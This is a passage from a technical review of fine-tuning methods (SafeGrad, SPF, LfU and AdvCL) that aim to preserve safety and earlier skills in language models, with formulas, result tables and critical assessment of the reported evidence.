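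Suppose a model has two parameters, the task gradient is (2, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). A step of size $\eta$ against the task gradient lowers the task loss by about $5\eta$ and raises the safety loss by $\eta$. Adding half the safety gradient to the task gradient gives (2, −0.5), and a step against this sum still raises the safety loss, by $0.5\eta$. Adding the full safety gradient gives (2, 0), and a step against that leaves the safety loss unchanged and lowers the task loss by $4\eta$.

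Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, calculate the right amount to add at every step. When the gradients conflict, they replace the task gradient with

$$g'_{\text{task}}=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

In the example, this gives (2, 0). SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient with a fixed weight, so the model also keeps training on safety. The dot product is negative in a conflict, so the formula adds a positive multiple of the safety gradient. The method is therefore still a weighted sum, but the safety gradient's weight adapts to the current conflict.

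For the safety loss, Yi and colleagues used $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$ on 100 harmful prompts, with the base model $p_0$ first. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, most of them film-review sentences from SST-2 and the rest harmful. These are the shares of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe answer, in per cent:

| Training | 5% harmful data | 25% harmful data |
|---|---:|---:|
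| ordinary SFT | 34.9 | 53.8 |
| SFT with safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Mixing in safety examples works well only when harmful data are rare. SafeGrad works well at both the lower and higher levels of harmful data, and its accuracy on the film reviews averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary SFT.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the gradient. SafeGrad gave the safety gradient the same weight as the task gradient, whereas 100 safety examples mixed into 1,000 others get only about a tenth of that weight. The safety loss also mattered. With ten safety examples, SafeGrad had an unsafe rate of 4.6% using the KL loss and 31.5% using SFT on refusals. Training with equal weights and the same KL loss, but without changing the task gradient, would show how much that change contributes. The full method used 3.8 times as much compute as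 ordinary SFT, measured as memory multiplied by time.

### Do harmless tasks conflict with safety?

Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict on harmless data, where the cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02. The cosine fell steadily as they added harmful examples, reaching −0.16 when all the data were harmful. Even then, removing the conflicting part shortens the task gradient by only 1.3%, which helps to explain why the method reduces accuracy so little.

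Zhang and colleagues report instead that the gradients mostly conflict, even on maths and code. They used different models and tasks, so both findings could be right. The gradient cosines they measured also moved above and below zero from step to step, and an average close to zero can include many steps where the gradients conflict.

Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), computes the safety gradient at each step from a single example, a request to bypass safety checks followed by a refusal. If this gradient conflicts with the task gradient, SPF finds the safety gradient's ten or so main directions in each weight matrix and removes them from the task gradient. Zhang and colleagues say ten are enough because the top ten directions account for 85% of the safety gradient in Llama (measured by squared singular values), compared with 45% of the maths gradient and 35% of the code gradient.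 Part of this difference may come from the length of the examples. Each token adds at most one direction to a matrix's gradient, so short refusals tend to produce fewer directions than long worked solutions.

After Llama was trained on the harmful examples, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time with SPF and 95.5% with ordinary SFT. After training on maths, the rates were 0% with SPF and 7.6% with SFT, while maths accuracy (84.7% and 84.9%) and MMLU scores (69.0% and 69.2%) were almost the same. On these measures, SPF preserved safety with little loss of maths skill or general knowledge compared with SFT.

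Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time against the original Mistral-7B, but only 1.8% of the time after SPF training on maths, even though SPF was meant only to preserve the original model's safety. This can happen because SPF leaves the task gradient unchanged when it agrees with the safety gradient, so those steps improve safety. The lower rate could also mean that the model refuses more requests of every kind, which neither MMLU nor a maths test would detect.

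Zhang and colleagues also prove that removing $k$ of a matrix's $r$ directions slows learning by a factor of at most $r/(r-k)$. Removing 10 of 4,096 directions would therefore slow learning by at most about 0.2%. But the proof assumes that the removed directions are random with respect to the task gradient, while SPF acts precisely when the two are related.

Research on training one network for several ordinary tasks also gives reason for caution. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that the amount of conflict between task gradients correlated poorly with final performance, and cites studies in which methods that reduce conflict did no better than plain weighted sums. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that some of these methods could end anywhere on the Pareto frontier, so the developer can't control the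 trade-off between tasks. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) tries to restore that control by adjusting all the gradients until no two conflict. The developer can then combine them with any non-negative weights, and the result won't conflict with any of the original gradients.

These objections apply less to safety, where the developer usually wants to keep one ability fixed while improving another. SafeGrad and SPF are designed for this case, but they need examples of the behaviour they should protect. A developer who wants to preserve everything a model knows can't supply examples of all of it.

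### Learning from a damaged copy

Learning-from-the-Undesirable (LfU), Nam and colleagues' method, needs no examples beyond the fine-tuning data. At each step, it makes a slightly damaged copy of the model and trains the model so that the damage changes its internal representations less.

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters $\phi$ to the current model. These can be LoRA matrices or a vector added to the activations of each layer.
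2. Take one step that raises the SFT loss, changing only the extra parameters:
$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\phi\,\ell_{\text{SFT}}}{\lVert\nabla_\phi\,\ell_{\text{SFT}}\rVert}$$
3. Run the training example through the model with and without the extra parameters, and record the activations $h'_{l,t}$ and $h_{l,t}$ at each layer $l$ and token $t$.
4. Update the model to lower
$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\lVert h_{l,t}-h'_{l,t}\rVert^2$$
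where $T$ is the number of tokens and $K$ the number of layers.

The main experiments use LoRA matrices with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$. The method resembles adversarial training, except that it damages the model instead of the input. FRPO also prepares a model for worse versions of itself, but during reinforcement learning.

Nam and colleagues compare LfU to data augmentation. Training uses a slightly corrupted form of each example, which should make the model less likely to memorise accidental patterns in a small dataset. The penalty may also act as extra training on the task, because the update treats the undamaged activations $h$ as a fixed target. Suppose the only activation is a single weight, now 0.8, and the right value is 1. The damaging step lowers the activation to 0.7. Training then raises the weight to bring 0.7 closer to 0.8, which also brings the undamaged activation closer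 to 1. In a real network, with many layers and tokens, the update that reduces the penalty may match the one that improves the task less closely.

This loss does not use the base model. The damaged copy comes from the current model, which may already differ greatly from the base model. If LfU preserves old abilities, it does so indirectly, by favouring updates that disturb the model less.

### LfU on Llama-3.1-8B

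Nam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on either a few thousand general instructions (Alpagasus Dolly 3k) or maths problems (GSM8K). They averaged its scores over three maths tests, four knowledge tests, two reasoning tests and two tests of what they call helpfulness, which cover truthfulness and recognising hateful text.

| Training | Maths | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
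|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| none (base model) | 37.9 | 72.9 | 66.1 | 44.0 |
| instructions, SFT | 37.0 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 50.6 |
| instructions, LfU | 43.2 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K, SFT | 51.5 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 44.1 |
| GSM8K, LfU | 54.2 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 45.7 |

The abstract reports a 16.8% improvement in maths, which is the relative gain from 37.0 to 43.2 (6.2 points) after instruction tuning. The introduction attributes this improvement to training on GSM8K, but the gain from that training was 2.7 points, or about 5%.

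More than two-thirds of the 6.2 points comes from one test, ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems. The base model scored 47.5 on it, the SFT model 41.3 and the LfU model 54.4. On the other two maths tests, LfU beat SFT by an average of 2.7 points.

With LfU, reasoning scores still fell below the base model's 66.1 after both kinds of training, to 64.9 and 65.6. A competing method that also trains the model to predict the instructions reached 66.9 on reasoning after instruction tuning, but only 38.4 in maths, so neither method is better on both.

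The maths average after GSM8K training also combines opposite results on new maths problems. Training on written solutions raised scores on ASDiv from 47.5 for the base model to 59.1 with SFT and 65.2 with LfU. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, it lowered them from 39.4 to 33.9 with SFT and 34.2 with LfU, so LfU recovered very little of the loss.

Losses were larger when Nam and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of the same model on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written answers. Its maths average fell from 60.5 to 52.4 with SFT and to 55.1 with LfU. It fell slightly less, to 56.9, with a method that first rewrites the training answers in the model's own words.

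### How much of the gain is real?

The maths results cover 17 combinations of five models and four training sets. LfU beat SFT in 16 of them, which is good evidence of a real effect. However, the median advantage was 1.1 points, and the advertised advantage of 6.2 points is the largest of the 17.

A single comparison is weak evidence. When the weight $\lambda$ is zero, LfU is the same as SFT, which scored 51.5 in maths after GSM8K training. A tiny weight should change little, but with $\lambda=0.1$ the score fell to 48.1. With $\lambda=5$ it was 54.2. Either a very weak penalty does surprising harm, or scores vary by a few points from run to run. Nam and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs.

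They also used the same learning rate and number of passes for every method. But the values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ they chose for LfU gave the best maths and knowledge scores on these same tests. Joshi and colleagues had shown how much SFT can improve when it is tuned for retention. An independent comparison that tuned both methods on separate data would be more convincing.

Simpler methods score nearly as well as LfU. Averaging the weights of the base and SFT models equally, as Wortsman and colleagues did for images, scored 53.1 in maths, 73.4 in knowledge and 65.4 in reasoning. That recovers more than half of LfU's advantage in maths without extra training. LfU takes 4.1 seconds per step, about three times as long as SFT, which takes 1.4. The version that adds a vector to each layer takes 2.3 seconds and scored 53.2 in maths.

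The size of the damaging step also matters. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the knowledge score from 73.5 to 60.4 and the maths score from 54.2 to 44.5. At the higher value, the penalty trained the model to match a badly damaged copy of itself. For the chat version of Llama, Nam and colleagues used an $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller and a $\lambda$ a hundred times larger, so both settings may need to be tuned again for a new model.

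### Rewording and harmful fine-tuning

Nam and colleagues also tested robustness to prompt wording by giving the GSM8K-trained models the test problems with five versions of the prompt written by ChatGPT. With LfU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the versions was 92.1% smaller than with SFT, and the average accuracy was higher. A standard deviation from five values is imprecise, but a reduction that large is hard to attribute to chance alone.

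In the safety experiment, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B were first trained to refuse harmful requests, one with SFT and the other with LfU, using 5,000 examples of refusals. Both then went through five steps of ordinary SFT on harmful answers. This attack did not use LfU, so any protection from LfU had to come from the earlier safety training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on three sets of harmful instructions.

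| Test | SFT, before | SFT, after | LfU, before | LfU, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HEx-PHI | 2.7 | 34.8 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| PureBad | 3.0 | 55.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| AdvBench | 0.2 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The best competing method on HEx-PHI ended at 24.2%, so LfU's advantage is large and much clearer than the improvement in maths. It also fits the design of LfU, which trains a model to change little after one harmful step. But five steps at the usual batch size cover only about 80 examples, and an attacker could train for far longer, so LfU may have only slowed the loss of safety. Nam and colleagues identified refusals only by matching keywords. They also did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, although a model trained only on refusals could easily refuse too many.

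None of these tests measures adversarial robustness in the usual sense. ChatGPT wrote the alternative prompts, which were not designed to make the model fail, and the harmful instructions were not disguised. In another test, random noise added to the inputs changed the activations less in LfU models than in the others, but random noise is much weaker than an optimised attack. The safety and maths results also come from separately trained models, so although the LfU objective helped with several goals, no single model in these experiments had to meet all of them.

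### Adversarial training across a sequence of tasks

ROAST, the earlier joint method, covers attacks and shifted data but not retention. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, combine attacks with retention instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in turn, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines, and measured how much of each earlier task the model still knew at the end. Their method, AdvCL, is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and three additions:

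- It trains on adversarial changes to the embeddings of some inputs, as Kim and colleagues did.
- It penalises features that come too close to the average features of the current task.
- It alters the embeddings of other inputs so that their features move towards the average of the previous task, and again trains for the correct answer. This should bring the features of the two tasks closer together.

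Each score below is the average of accuracy on the classification tasks and, on the writing tasks, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. Forgetting is the average drop from each task's best score to its final score. All figures are averaged over three runs, and those measured under attack are also averaged over five kinds of attack.

| Training | Score | Forgetting | Score under attack | Forgetting under attack |
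|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| tasks in turn | 55.2 | 3.4 | 37.5 | 8.8 |
| with adversarial embeddings | 55.9 | 2.7 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| with all three additions | 56.6 | 1.5 | 44.2 | 2.8 |
| with old examples | 55.6 | 1.7 | 40.9 | 3.9 |
| with old examples and adversarial embeddings | 57.9 | 1.3 | 45.8 | 2.6 |

AdvCL improved all four measures with about 37.5% more computation. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced forgetting even without the other two additions, whereas Dong and colleagues had argued that it increases forgetting in BERT. The different result may be due to the very small alterations. At the default strength, the nearest word to each altered embedding was always the original word. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect, so the adversarial direction mattered.

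The method in the last row keeps 2% of the examples from each earlier task (40 per task) and mixes them into later training. Combined with adversarial embeddings, it beat the full AdvCL method on every measure in the table. AdvCL remains useful when a developer can't keep old data, for example because a customer owns it.

The gains under attack are also narrower than they look, because four of the five attacks alter embeddings, much as the training does, and only one changes words. AdvCL's tests use no new datasets for the same tasks, so they do not measure OOD generalisation. They measure forgetting of the tasks learned during the sequence, not of the broad knowledge from pretraining that concerned Nam and colleagues.

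AdvCL is as sensitive as LfU to the strength of the alteration, but less predictably. With adversarial embeddings alone, forgetting was 2.7 points at a strength of 0.10, 6.0 at 0.15 and 1.6 at 0.30. Liu and colleagues suggest that medium alterations disturb training without smoothing it consistently, though chance could explain some of the pattern. At 0.30, adversarial embeddings alone matched the full method on average score and forgetting, but earlier tasks improved later ones by only 0.2 points, compared with about 2.6 with the full method.
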